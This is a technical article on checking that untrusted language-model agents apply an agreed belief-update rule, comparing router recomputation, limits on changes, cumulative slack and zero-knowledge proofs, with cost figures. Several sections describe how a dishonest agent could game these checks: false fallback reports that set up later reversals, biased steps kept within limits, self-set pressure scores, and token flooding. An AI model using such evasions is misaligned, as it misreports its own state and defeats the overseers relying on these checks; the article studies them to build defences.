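# Verifying That Untrusted Agents Applied the Agreed Belief-Update Rule, at Acceptable Cost

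## A router that recomputes every update

In some multi-agent AI systems, several agents built on language models exchange messages and evidence about a question, and the system keeps an explicit record of how probable each agent considers each possible answer. The designers fix in advance the rule for changing that record when evidence arrives. An agent that computes its own changes could cite genuine evidence and still report the wrong probabilities, so someone has to check that it applied the rule.

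The most direct way to do this is to have another program do the calculation. This program, the router, sits between the agents, stores each agent's belief state (the recorded probabilities for a fixed list of hypotheses) and computes every new state. Agents send arguments and evidence but no numbers, so they have no numbers to falsify. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) makes this the default design of its protocol, PBRC. The router is the baseline for every other check, which must either use fewer resources or work somewhere the router does not.

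Alqithami also describes a lighter router, a gate that checks whether the agent had valid evidence for changing its mind and then accepts whatever new probabilities the agent reports. In another variant, the agent attaches a proof that it computed them correctly, though Alqithami treats this as optional and names no proof system. PBRC's central guarantee, that talk without evidence cannot raise an agent's recorded confidence, holds only if the router computes the update or checks a proof of it. With the gate alone, PBRC supports claims about the recorded reasons for an update but not about the new probabilities.

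### One round at the router

A contract is a public list, fixed before the agents start talking. It holds triggers (conditions on the evidence), an update operator for each trigger (the function that computes the new belief state from the old one and the evidence), a priority order among the triggers, and a cautious fallback operator for rounds in which no trigger applies. When an agent receives a batch of messages, its event for that round, the router does the following:

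1. It extracts every evidence token from the messages. A token is a checkable item such as a signed tool output.
2. It validates each token and sets aside those that fail.
3. It finds all the triggers that the event satisfies. If there are none, it applies the fallback and records that no trigger held.
4. If several triggers hold, it selects the one that ranks highest.
5. It collects a witness for that trigger, meaning a set of valid tokens that is enough to make the trigger true. An empty witness sends the round to the fallback.
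6. It computes the operator that the contract attaches to the trigger and stores the result as the new belief state.
7. It logs the new state with a certificate, which names the trigger and the witness.

The receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) show what a token could look like. Each one contains an identifier, the tool's name, separate hashes (short fingerprints) of the tool's input and output, a timestamp, and a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The software that runs the tools has the key and the language model does not, so the model cannot make up a receipt for a call that never happened.

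In Alqithami's running example, an agent thinks a news claim is 60% likely to be true. A peer writes that everyone agrees the claim is false, but attaches nothing. No trigger fires, so the router applies the fallback, which mixes the old belief with an even split: new belief = (1 − λ) × old belief + λ × even split. With λ = 0.1, the value in Alqithami's simulations, 60% becomes 59%. In the next round, a peer sends a verified citation that contradicts the claim, and the highest-ranking trigger fires. If its operator divides the odds by four (the weight of one token in a later experiment by Alqithami), odds of 1.44 to 1 become 0.36 to 1, and the router records 26%. Under the gate-only design, the agent could have shown the same citation and reported 1%.

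### What each step costs

Alqithami splits the cost of one round into six terms and adds them up:

cost of a round = parsing + validation + witness check + check of the full event and the priority order + update + logging

Parsing means reading the messages and extracting the tokens. This work grows with the volume of messages peers send, including junk. Validation checks a token's format, its signature and anything else its type requires, which for a tool output can mean running the tool again.

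The witness term depends on whether the router is given an assignment of tokens to the trigger's roles or has to find one. If the trigger has k roles and M simple conditions, confirming a given assignment takes about k + M lookups. Finding one from scratch can take up to nᵏ attempts with n valid tokens, or a million attempts for three roles and a hundred tokens.

A good witness doesn't prove that the right trigger was chosen, so the formula has a separate term for the full event and the priority order. A three-token witness can prove that a low-ranking trigger holds without showing that no higher-ranking one did. A trigger such as "more tokens support the claim than contradict it" can also be true of the witness but false of the full event, because the witness may leave out contradicting tokens.

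The update term is the one that a check of operator compliance (whether the new state really is the agreed operator's output) is about, and it is tiny for the kind of operator PBRC has in mind. Take a log-odds update over m hypotheses. The router adds to the logarithm of each probability a weight w for what the new token says about that hypothesis, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

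$$s(h) = \log b(h) + w(h), \qquad b'(h) = \frac{e^{s(h)}}{\sum_{g} e^{s(g)}}$$

Recomputing an update over m hypotheses takes m logarithms, m additions, m exponentials, m − 1 additions for the sum, and m divisions, or 5m − 1 operations. With ten hypotheses that is 49 operations, which compiled code should finish in less than a microsecond. Each further token requires at most m more additions and another signature check.

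An early version of Alqithami's paper identified token validation as the main source of overhead in typical deployments. The revised version says only that the overhead depends on the implementation. Timings from other agent systems support the early version, at least where the operator is small. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that checking one signature takes about 89 microseconds on an ordinary eight-core machine, and *AIP* (2026) reports about 49 in the faster of its two implementations. Even if the ten-hypothesis update took a full microsecond, checking one signature would take some 50 to 90 times as long, and the list would need roughly 500 to 900 hypotheses for the update to take as long as the check. Logging is also fast, since *Authenticated Workflows* reports that it takes under 15 microseconds to extend a hash chain, a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the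 one before.

All of this takes little compute compared with running the agents themselves. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), all the identity, trust and logging checks for a request with one tool call take about 174 microseconds on a laptop, or about 0.02% of a one-second model call. Careless engineering can make verification much slower. *CATP* (2026) reports a median of 174 milliseconds, a thousand times as long, to verify a receipt by rehashing a file, checking one signature and comparing one fingerprint. That figure covers the running time of a complete command, and the cryptography can account for very little of it.

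Validation becomes much slower when it requires judgement. Confirming that a token is authentic doesn't establish whether the passage it quotes supports the hypothesis. Asking a language model to decide takes 150 to 500 milliseconds per check, according to the figures in *Authenticated Workflows*, and the answer may be wrong. In Alqithami's test on scientific claims, a model labelled passages as supporting or contradicting a claim. When it chose one of these labels, it was right 56% of the time on the tuning data and 51% on a second set, against a target of 80%. A router can apply the agreed operator perfectly to such unreliable labels and still record a poor belief.

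### Flooding the router with tokens

Because validation accounts for most of the router's work, the obvious attack is to send many tokens. Alqithami simulates an event in which only one of N tokens is relevant. A router that checks tokens in random order and stops when it finds the relevant one needs (N + 1)/2 checks on average, since that token is equally likely to be in any position. If the attacker controls the order and puts the relevant token last, the router makes all N checks.

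The simulation counts checks but does not time them. If each check took 89 microseconds, checking a pile of 1,000 tokens would take 45 milliseconds on average and 89 at worst, which would be acceptable in most systems. If the validator were a language model that took 150 milliseconds per check, the same pile would take 75 seconds on average and 150 at worst.

Even the average-case saving is limited, because the router can stop early only when it finds the highest-ranking trigger. To accept a lower one, it has to rule out every higher-ranking trigger. It also cannot stop early if the operator counts tokens, because then every valid token changes the answer.

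Alqithami proposes capping validation per round and using the fallback when the budget runs out. The cap keeps a flooder from creating false confidence, but it lets the flooder keep a mistaken belief in place by burying the correction. Alqithami also supplies a reference router, a small working implementation that uses the fallback whenever it cannot complete a decision. It never drops some tokens and then accepts a lower-ranking trigger based on the rest, because an attacker could then use a flood to hide the one token that would have fired a higher trigger.

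Honest agents cause a milder version of the same load when they forward all their information in every round. One of Alqithami's experiments has 25 agents, five tokens and eight rounds. A shared router that didn't store its earlier results could have to perform up to 1,000 validations. One that stored its signature checks would need five, but it would still have to check each time whether a token was fresh and fitted the current question.

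### What the tests of the reference router cover

The reference router holds the belief state, uses the full set of valid tokens to select the highest-ranking trigger, runs the operator, and checks the resulting numbers before committing them. Alqithami's 27 regression tests include checks of priority, witnesses, freshness, numerical failures, and the integrity of the stored state.

A larger comparison checks the router against the faster code that Alqithami used for the simulations. It runs two trials at six rates of labelling error, each once with independent errors and once with fully correlated ones. With three evidence thresholds, 25 agents and eight rounds, that makes 14,400 belief changes. In every case, both programs produced exactly the same probabilities and the same decisions to accept or reject. This is decent evidence that two programs by the same author implement the same rule,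 but it provides no evidence about cheating, since no agent in the experiment tried to cheat. The exact match is still useful because it shows that, with an operator this small, anyone who repeats the calculation can require an identical result, at least on the same software, without having to agree on a tolerance.

Alqithami acknowledges the router's limits. It relies on the local functions that judge tokens and compute operators without verifying them. It also omits signature checking, which is probably the largest source of overhead in a real deployment. It handles only conditions on finite sets of tokens, not the full logical language PBRC uses to define triggers. Anyone with access to its logs can alter them.

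### What a later replay needs

Someone who was not there may want to repeat the calculation afterwards. Alqithami proves that this is possible if the log fixes every input of the transition

$$b_{t+1} = F(b_t, X_t, c_t, r_t)$$

where b is the belief state, X the full set of tokens that the agent received together with their labels, c the public context (the time, for example), and r any choice by the router or its validators that the other inputs do not determine. The log therefore needs the initial belief state, the contract, the versions of the validators, and these inputs for every round. It can omit the agents' rhetoric, provided that neither the triggers nor the operators depend on it.

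The certificate names the trigger and the tokens that justified it, but an auditor can't reliably recompute the update from those tokens alone. Alqithami gives a minimal counterexample in which the operator sets a probability to 0.6 when tokens a and b arrive together. Token a alone can witness the trigger, but the operator is free to return something else for a alone. The problem also occurs with quite ordinary operators. Suppose an agent starts at 50%, three tokens support a hypothesis and two contradict it, and each token multiplies or divides the odds by four. The correct result is odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The three supporting tokens are a valid witness for "at least three in favour, and more in favour than against". But an auditor who replayed the update from those three would get odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and would accuse an honest router of fraud.

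The log should also include rounds in which nothing seemed to happen. Five fallback rounds at λ = 0.1 take a two-way belief from 90% to 74%, so an auditor who did not know about them would start the next calculation from the wrong probability.

The log must also resist tampering, and a hash chain alone protects it only partly. In a short test, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports that a hash chain exposed altered entries and forged signatures but not the deletion of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Periodically depositing the chain's current length and latest fingerprint with an outside party would make such deletions detectable. Checking an intact log takes little processor time. *Notarized Agents* (2026) puts the figure at about 32 seconds for 100,000 signed receipts.

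### When recomputation is not enough

A proof of correct computation, or a signed hardware statement about which code ran (an attestation), can replace only the update term in the cost formula. The router still has to parse the messages, validate the tokens and work out which trigger ranks highest, unless the proof also covers those steps, which makes it larger. For ten hypotheses, the proof would save the router 49 operations, but checking it takes cryptographic work similar to checking a signature, which is more work than the router would save. Proofs and attestations are worth considering only where the router cannot do the calculation or where its result would not satisfy someone whose assurance matters, which can happen under four conditions.

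**Private inputs.** The router can recompute a PBRC update because it sees both of the operator's inputs, the belief state and the event. It can't do so if an input is confidential, for example if two hospitals' agents pool suspicions about a drug and one of them weighs patient records that its hospital may not disclose. Often, a validator that both hospitals trust can read the record and sign a label ("supports the hypothesis, confidence 0.9"). If the operator uses only the label, the router can recompute as before. Alqithami's token types already include signed judgements of this sort. A proof becomes worth considering when the operator needs the confidential figures themselves.

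Recomputing updates takes much longer when the update operator is itself a large model. Alqithami's experiment has 25 agents and eight rounds, which makes 200 updates. Together they take well under a millisecond with log-odds arithmetic, but several minutes of computing if each one is a model call of a second or more. If the agent runs the model and the router repeats the run, every update is computed twice. Running it only on the router avoids this, but whoever runs the router then has to host a model for every agent, and the model's owner may refuse to hand it over. Results are also harder to compare. Alqithami warns that differences in hardware and software libraries can prevent identical output even with the model's randomness switched off.

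If no single router is trusted by all parties, each party can run its own, provided the operator takes little compute and the inputs can be shared. Ten firms would each repeat only 49 operations, and a deterministic rule would give them all the same answer. They would still have to agree on the event. If a router silently drops a token, it computes a correct update on the wrong evidence, and a proof about the operator would still be valid. If the parties cannot all run copies, they might place a single router inside protected hardware.

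A regulator or other third party who must check later can replay the complete log, if they have it, or re-run a random sample of the updates. Access is usually the difficulty, because the tokens may be confidential or the log may no longer exist. The third party also needs signatures that they can check but not forge. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* uses the same secret key to create and check its receipts, so an outsider who could verify them could also forge them. Public-key signatures, such as those in *CATP*, avoid this problem because an outsider needs only the records and a 113-byte public key to check them.

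## Checking limits on the change instead of the exact operator

A router that cannot repeat an agent's calculation may still have access to the belief state before and after it. The router can then check that the change was small enough, or went in the right direction, without knowing how the agent calculated it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that relies on such limits, the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS). EB-MAS has no agreed update formula. A language model proposes a change, and the software around it (the runtime) determines how much of that change to store.

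### How EB-MAS limits an update

An update goes through three stages, which Li and colleagues call propose, verify and commit. In the propose stage, the model reads an incoming message and drafts an update. The draft specifies which belief should change and by how much, and cites passages as evidence. It also includes a score for how heavily the message relies on pressure, such as urgency, appeals to authority or emotional framing.

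In the verify stage, the runtime checks signatures, timestamps and sender identities, and traces every source to its origin. Five agents quoting the same press release count as one source. When information about a source is missing or contradictory, a high-impact update has to wait for further verification.

In the commit stage, the evidence must be traceable and its quality score Q must reach a minimum. The runtime then calculates the largest change in belief strength that it will allow:

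$$B = \eta \, Q \, (1-u)(1-r)$$

Here η sets the overall scale, u is the uncertainty about the proposition, and r is the pressure score. Suppose η = 1, Q = 0.8 and u = 0.25. A message that applies no pressure can move the belief by up to 0.6, so a proposed increase of 0.5 goes through in full. If r is 0.5, the limit falls to 0.3 and the runtime cuts the increase to 0.3. The runtime can also quarantine or reject an update.

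The runtime also keeps a history for each belief and compares the belief's current strength with all the evidence gathered so far. It therefore checks ten small edits as strictly as one large edit, but strong new evidence can still reverse an earlier conclusion.

Li and colleagues designed EB-MAS for a model that outsiders are trying to mislead, not for one that falsifies its own reports. The model supplies the pressure score with its draft, so a dishonest agent could set the score to zero and raise its own limit. With untrusted agents, the runtime would have to produce every score in the formula itself.

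### What the EB-MAS experiments found

The most relevant experiment ran for four rounds with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as the agent. Some attacks made a claim from a single origin appear to come from several sources. In others, a trusted source shifted its meaning a little each round, or a belief grew stronger than its evidence justified. The agent first decided whether to authorise each update, and the defence then decided whether to store it.

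| Defence | Unsafe updates stored (of 240 attacks) | Harmless updates blocked (of 219) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified origins | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on source information | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without its source-dependence and cumulative checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

Without those two checks, EB-MAS stopped nothing that the agent had let through. This is partly because Li and colleagues matched the attacks and the harmless cases on the number of apparent sources, the support in the evidence and the declared reliability, so a check on single updates had little basis for telling them apart. They also removed both checks together, so each check's contribution is unknown. The attacks were of the kinds that these checks target, so a perfect score against them is weak evidence of performance against attackers who adapt. Even on this test, the 95% confidence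 intervals extend to 1.6% for the failure rate and 1.7% for the false-block rate.

EB-MAS did block some harmless cases in a larger experiment, which used 1,013 deceptive requests involving images and 1,013 harmless ones. The undefended model gave unsafe answers to 68% of the deceptive requests, according to an automatic judge. A language model that simply accepted or rejected each update let through 37 unsafe answers (3.7%) but blocked 254 harmless cases (25%). EB-MAS let through 83 (8.2%) and blocked 25 (2.5%). Li and colleagues then tuned the EB-MAS threshold on half of the harmless cases and tested it on the other half. A setting that blocked 3.0% of the held-out harmless cases let through 6.7% of the attacks, and one that blocked 18.7% let through 1.8%. These counts are rough, since a second automatic judge agreed with the first only 82% of the time.

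In a third experiment, with 400 attacks on an agent's choice of tools, EB-MAS stopped every attack, but so did a plain list of trusted tools. Li and colleagues did not measure the overhead of verification in any of these experiments. Computing the limit takes a few multiplications, but a language model has to read each message first, and that probably accounts for nearly all the overhead.

### Testing PBRC's fallback from the outside

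PBRC allows a much simpler check in rounds where no trigger applies, because its fallback needs only two properties. Suppose the agent computes the fallback itself and reports the result. The router, which has kept the last accepted state, tests two things:

1. The top set, meaning the hypothesis or hypotheses with the highest recorded probability, is the same before and after.
2. The highest probability has not risen.

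If a report fails either test, the router keeps the old state.

These tests are enough for every PBRC guarantee that depends only on those two properties. Alqithami does not state this result for reported updates, but it follows from the paper's theorems. Their proofs use nothing about the fallback except that it passes both tests. If every accepted step from round s to round t passes, the steps chain together:

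$$\mathrm{top}(b_t) = \mathrm{top}(b_s), \qquad \max_h b_t(h) \le \max_h b_s(h)$$

It makes no difference how the agent chose its numbers. It may have used another formula, tossed a coin or followed the crowd.

Talk without evidence therefore cannot raise an agent's highest probability or lead a group of agents to a confident false consensus that it did not already have. The router rejects any change to an agent's top set in a round without an accepted certificate, so if no valid evidence ever enters the system, no top set changes.

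Neither test can be loosened, because Alqithami proves that the top set stays the same through every possible run without evidence if and only if it stays the same at every single step, and proves the same for the highest probability. The router must also compare the whole top set. If an agent changes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 40% and 20% without evidence, the old favourite is still at the top and the highest probability has fallen, but a second hypothesis now ties with it. Since ties matter, the contract should fix how many decimal places a report may have.

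With m hypotheses, the tests take 3m operations, or 30 for ten hypotheses, if the router has stored the old top set and its probability. It needs m − 1 comparisons to find the new maximum, 2m to check which hypotheses reach it and whether they did before, and one to compare the two maxima. Recomputing the agreed fallback, the mix with an even split, takes m multiplications, m additions and m comparisons with the report, which is also 3m. So the tests help only when the router does not know the fallback formula, for instance because each agent uses a private model to decide how far to lower its confidence.

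### False reports that pass both tests

An agent can use the remaining freedom to set up a later reversal. Suppose it is 90% confident in a true claim and a round passes without evidence. The agreed fallback would lower this to 86%, but the agent reports 51%, which passes both tests. One token against the claim then arrives, and the operator divides the odds by four. This lowers the agent's confidence from 51% to 21%, whereas an agent at 86% would have dropped to 61% and still favored the claim. The certificate for the reversal cites a genuine token, but the reversal would not have happened without the false report in the previous round.

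With three or more hypotheses, the agent can also shift probability among those below the leading one. Say it holds A at 50%, B at 30% and C at 20%, and in a round without evidence it reports 50%, 1% and 49%. A valid token then cuts A's weight to a quarter of its previous value. Under the agreed rules B would lead with 48%, but after the false report C leads with 78%.

PBRC's guarantees still hold in both cases because they cover only the top set and the highest probability. However, the tests don't establish the exact path of the beliefs or Alqithami's result that confidence decays at a known rate while no trigger fires. The router could also cap how much probability may move in one round. The agreed fallback moves less than a share λ of the total, which is 10% here, so a 10% cap would catch both reports.

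### Limiting the size of a permitted change

When a trigger fires, the top set may change and confidence may rise, so the router needs a different limit. Alqithami recommends operators that cap the change in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), at each step. A contract that uses such an operator already specifies the largest change the router should accept.

In the running example, the verified citation should lower the agent's belief in the news claim from 59% to 26%, a change of log 4 in log-odds. The table compares two limits. The first allows a change of up to log 4 in either direction, and the second also requires that the belief not move against the evidence.

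| Reported belief | Change in the odds | Limit on size | Limit on size and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | divided by 142 | caught | caught |
| 20% | divided by 5.8 | caught | caught |
| 26.46% (correct) | divided by 4 | passes | passes |
| 40% | divided by 2.2 | passes | passes |
| 59% | none | passes | passes |
| 80% | multiplied by 2.8 | passes | caught |
| 95% | multiplied by 13 | caught | caught |

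The limit on the size of the change catches the 1% report that a gate-only router would have accepted. But it accepts anything from 26% to 85%, so an agent could become more confident in a claim after seeing evidence against it. Checking the direction of the change as well narrows the range to between 26% and 59%, which still lets the agent ignore the citation. A minimum step of log 2 would narrow it further, to between 26% and 42%, and force the agent to change its mind. If the router keeps tightening the limits, it ends up recomputing the operator.

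Within these limits, an agent can also treat the same evidence differently depending on who sent it. Its belief might drop to 26% when an ally sends the citation but to 58% when a rival does. Alqithami proves that this cannot happen if the contract ignores everything but the valid tokens and the router enforces the exact update. Limits on the change don't provide that guarantee, because both reports pass the check.

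### Small biases that add up

The main objection to limits is that an agent can favor the same side every time without breaking them. Suppose the agent at 59% receives five tokens for the claim and five against, one per round. An honest agent would end where it started, but a biased one could take the full step of log 4 for each supporting token and not move for the others. Every report would be within the limits on size and direction, yet the odds would grow by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024 and the agent would end at 99.9%. If the limits also required a minimum step of log 2, it would still reach 98%.

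Attackers exploit the room that such limits leave in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and a server combines their updates. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tests a server that limits the size of each update. The attacker scales every malicious update exactly to the limit. In one setting, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with one malicious participant. A much tighter limit would stop the attack but make the shared model far less accurate.

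The router can reply with a limit on the total. It stores the agent's starting belief b₀ and counts the distinct valid tokens for the claim (n₊) and against it (n₋). After each triggered update it requires

$$\left|\,\mathrm{logit}(b_t) - \mathrm{logit}(b_0) - (n_+ - n_-)\log 4\,\right| \le s$$

where logit means log-odds and s is the total slack. This suits an operator that starts again from b₀ in every triggered round, as the one in Alqithami's experiment with 25 agents does. With s = log 2, the agent that has seen five tokens on each side must report between 42% and 74%, however many rounds it took. That rules out 99.9%, though the slack can still decide which hypothesis leads when the evidence is balanced. With s = 0, the check is full recomputation.

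The limit has to use the net evidence. If the router only capped total upward movement at log 4 per supporting token, it would stop an agent from counting one token five times but would still accept the biased agent's five full steps.

The minimum workable s depends on how much honest reports vary. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a server that ignores each participant's history cannot in general reach the best solution, because attackers can hide small biases in the natural noise of honest updates. The error they can force grows with their share of the participants and with the variance of that noise. Log-odds arithmetic has no such noise, so s only needs to cover rounding. If the operator is a language model, honest results differ from run to run, so s must be large enough to allow that variation, and a dishonest agent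 can hide a bias within it.

Keeping a history helps against noisy reports. Karimireddy and colleagues average each participant's updates over time, which shrinks honest noise and makes a steady bias easier to detect. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026), a filter that accumulated deviations removed the attacker after 28 rounds at attack strength 0.3 and after 10 rounds at 0.8, while a filter that looked at each round separately never removed it. The accumulating filter missed attacks of strength 0.2 or less, but these changed the model's accuracy by no more than 0.001. That is less reassuring for belief states, where a slight bias can reverse a decision if two hypotheses are almost equally likely.

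If the router learns what is normal from past reports, an attacker can also target that history. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes an attacker who gradually shifts such a learned reference, keeping each step below the detection threshold. A limit calculated from the contract and the distinct valid tokens avoids this, because an agent's earlier reports cannot change it.

Any cumulative limit also needs stable identities, because an agent that had used up its slack could otherwise rejoin under a new name and start again. Karimireddy and colleagues show that keeping a history no longer helps if different participants can turn malicious in every round, and they suggest registering all participants in advance.

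## Zero-knowledge proofs of a small update rule

Limits on the change leave an agent some room to cheat. A zero-knowledge proof removes that room. It is a short piece of data that convinces anyone who checks it, including the router, that the agent did a calculation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the agent's private inputs. For operators as small as those Alqithami uses, the arithmetic is easy to prove, and most of the work is in showing that the inputs are genuine.

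### Writing the operator as constraints

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the contract first fixes a scale. With S = 10,000, a belief of 59% becomes P = 5,900. In the running example, a verified citation divides the odds by four, which in terms of probabilities means

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + 4(1-p)} = \frac{p}{4 - 3p}$$

In whole numbers, the new belief P′ should be S·P / (4S − 3P), rounded to the nearest unit. The agent does this division privately. It gets 59,000,000 / 22,300 = 2,645.7 and sets P′ = 2,646. The proof never repeats the division, because multiplying back is enough to check the answer:

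$$\left|\,P'(4S - 3P) - S \cdot P\,\right| \le \frac{4S - 3P}{2}$$

Here the left side is 5,800 and the right side is 11,150, so the answer passes. The left side would be 16,500 for an answer of 2,645 and 28,100 for 2,647, so both would fail.

The inequality takes more constraints (the equations that the proof covers) than the multiplication. Proof systems check equations, and their arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, so "not negative" has no direct meaning. The agent therefore writes the number in binary, and the constraints check that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits, weighted by powers of two, sum to the number. If D is 4S − 3P and e is the difference inside the bars, then both D − 2e and D + 2e must fit in 17 binary digits. Checking that P and P′ lie between 0 and S takes four more numbers of 14 digits each. With one multiplication, 90 digit checks and six sums, the whole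 update takes 97 constraints.

The same method works for longer lists of hypotheses. If the contract states each weight as a ratio, such as 1 to 4, the agent multiplies each probability by its weight and divides each product by the sum of the products, so the proof needs no logarithms or exponentials. With ten hypotheses, rounding can make the total differ from the required sum by up to five units, so the contract has to specify which hypothesis's probability to adjust.

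Rounding causes two other problems that a contract should settle in advance. The first occurs only at a starting belief of 99.2% at this scale, where the exact answer is 96.875%, halfway between two units, so both neighbours pass the check. The second, more serious problem is that supporting tokens can't raise a stored belief of zero, because multiplying zero by four gives zero. An agent that starts at 59% reaches zero after eight contradicting tokens in a row. A minimum of one unit, or a much larger S, avoids this.

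### From constraints to a proof

The agent must also tie the calculation to its last accepted belief and to a real token. One update could go as follows:

1. The router holds a commitment to the old belief, a fingerprint that fixes the value without revealing it. It also fixes the event for the round by fingerprinting the messages it delivered.
2. The agent fills in every value that the constraints mention, including P, P′, the binary digits, the token and the token's signature. Together these values form the witness.
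3. The agent encodes the witness as polynomials and commits to them. A hash of those commitments then selects random points at which the agent must evaluate the polynomials. If any constraint fails, the required identity between the polynomials fails at almost every point, so a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.
4. The router checks the proof against the public values: the contract, the fingerprints of the event and of both belief states, the agent's identity and the round number. If the proof passes, the router stores the new fingerprint.

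Without the round number, an agent could save a valid proof of a move from 59% to 26% and submit it again the next time its belief stood at 59%.

P has only 10,001 possible values, so anyone could uncover a hidden belief by fingerprinting them all and finding the match. The agent prevents this by mixing a long random number into each fingerprint. It must also keep the new belief hidden, because anyone who knew it could run the operator in reverse to recover the old one. At this scale, 5,900 is the only old belief that leads to 2,646. If other agents need to know something about the result, the proof can reveal a single fact, such as that "false" now leads.

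The proof also carries over any error in the values the agent committed to. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), which measures a gateway for proofs about agents' private data, calls the difference between a committed value and the true one the source-integrity gap. If the value comes from a signed token, the remaining uncertainty is whether the signer was right.

### Proving that the evidence is genuine

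Standard hashes and signatures use operations that take many constraints to express in a proof system's arithmetic. According to *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), one SHA3 hash can take about 150,000 constraints, about 1,500 times as many as the belief update. The circuit in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) has a similar imbalance. It uses 847 constraints to check that times are consistent and 25,153 to tie the proof to the hash of a text.

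The router and the agents can compute their own fingerprints with Poseidon, a hash function that cryptographers designed for proofs and that takes a small fraction of the work. They can't choose how an outside tool signs its output, and it will probably use a standard scheme. If the token is public, the router should check the signature itself, outside the proof. In tests from *Execution Proof Performance Report*, posted on the forum of the blockchain project Anoma, proving sixteen transactions took 45.4 seconds with a signature check for each inside the proof and 18.5 seconds without, a difference of about 1.7 seconds per transaction.

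A confidential token has to stay inside the proof, but a purpose-built circuit can handle it quickly. *Vega* (Kaviani and Setty, 2026) proves facts about a digital driving licence, such as that the holder is over 18, without revealing the birthdate. The proof covers checking two signatures, hashing a 1,920-byte document, extracting a field and testing its value. On a machine with 16 virtual processors, it takes 92 milliseconds to produce and 23 to verify, and occupies 108 kilobytes. The techniques work for any signed document with a fixed byte format, which would include an evidence token, and 97 further constraints should make little difference. The 92 milliseconds exclude a preparation step that the holder performs once per document. That suits a licence, which people show many times, better than a token that an agent uses in one update.

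### Circuits and virtual machines

Vega's speed depends on a hand-written circuit, a set of constraints for one task. Changing the rule means changing the circuit. Some proof systems, including the widely used Groth16, then need a new trusted setup, a procedure that is secure only if at least one participant destroys their secret. The alternative is a zkVM, a virtual machine with a fixed set of constraints for a whole processor. A developer writes the rule in an ordinary language such as Rust, compiles it, and proves that the processor ran the machine code.

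This convenience is expensive for short programs. On two tasks in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025), the zkVM RISC Zero needed 57 and 4.2 seconds where a Groth16 circuit needed 0.04 and 0.15. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares eight circuit systems and seven zkVMs on an Apple M1 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Its results from the first quarter of 2026 include the following:

| Task | System | Proving time | Memory | Verification time |
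|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon hash of 16 numbers | Plonky2 (circuit) | 15 ms | 4.7 MB | 1.5 ms |
| SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes | Binius (circuit) | 103 ms | 160 MB | 28.7 ms |
| SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes | Miden (zkVM) | 35.6 s | 11.1 GB | 1.5 ms |
| One ECDSA signature | Miden (zkVM) | 346 ms | 36 MB | 0.9 ms |

Miden proves a signature a hundred times faster than a hash because its processor has a built-in instruction for the signature's mathematics. The choice of hash matters as much to Plonky2, which uses 9.4 gigabytes for SHA-256. Proof sizes range from about 1 kilobyte for Groth16 to 12 megabytes for Ligetron's proof of a signature, while RISC Zero's stay at 218 kilobytes. Although Groth16's proofs are small, its prover must first download 592 megabytes of parameters for SHA-256.

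*A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak, 2026), a second benchmark, likewise finds that no type of system is best on every measure. It describes zkVMs as easier to program but with larger proofs and higher memory use. For PBRC's operator alone, a zkVM looks like a bad choice, because 97 constraints are not hard to write. It makes more sense for a contract with a dozen triggers, text matching and freshness rules, because a hand-written circuit for all that would be difficult to get right and keep up to date.

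However, a zkVM can introduce errors of its own. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reports seven bugs in three zkVMs: SP1, Pico and OpenVM. Some were completeness bugs, which stop an honest user from proving a correct result. In PBRC, such a bug would send an honest agent's update to the fallback. The testers also reproduced a known soundness bug in RISC Zero, which could let a false claim pass verification. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines errors introduced earlier, during compilation. A proof covers the compiled machine code, so if the compiler mistranslates the operator, a valid proof certifies the wrong rule.

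### Prezta: an untrusted client evaluates the policy

Access control offers a measured case with much the same structure as a belief update. *Prezta* (Wei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) considers industrial devices, such as substation relays, that have too little computing power to evaluate a modern access policy. Operators usually put a more powerful gateway next to each device and then have to keep every gateway secure. Prezta removes the gateway and makes the person requesting access evaluate the policy instead.

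A trusted authority compiles the policy and signs a fingerprint of the machine code, and the device stores this fingerprint. The client obtains a signed identity token, runs the policy in RISC Zero on its computer, and sends the device the request with a proof. The device checks the proof against the stored fingerprint. It also compares the public inputs with what it can observe, such as the time and the client's network address, because a client could otherwise run the policy correctly on made-up inputs and still produce a valid proof.

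Wei and colleagues ran 323 policies from a standard test suite on a server with 16 virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. Proving took about 14 seconds for some policies and about 28 for the rest, with almost nothing in between, because RISC Zero pads every run to the next power of two in processor cycles. A policy that needs slightly more than 131,072 cycles is padded to 262,144. Even an empty program is padded to 32,768 cycles and takes 3.8 seconds to prove. The proofs are 238 to 250 kilobytes, and verification takes 14 to 15.5 milliseconds. Wei and colleagues consider this fast enough for weak devices, but they timed verification on the same server, so a substation relay would presumably take longer.

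Those figures required heavy optimisation. The most demanding policy first took 1,302 seconds. Built-in instructions for hashing and for the token's RSA signature cut this to 176 seconds, and preparing the text patterns in advance cut it to 27. After that, the signature check used 45% of the program's own cycles and text matching used 47%, which left about 9% for everything else, including the policy's logic. Without the signature check, 89% of the policies took about 7 seconds.

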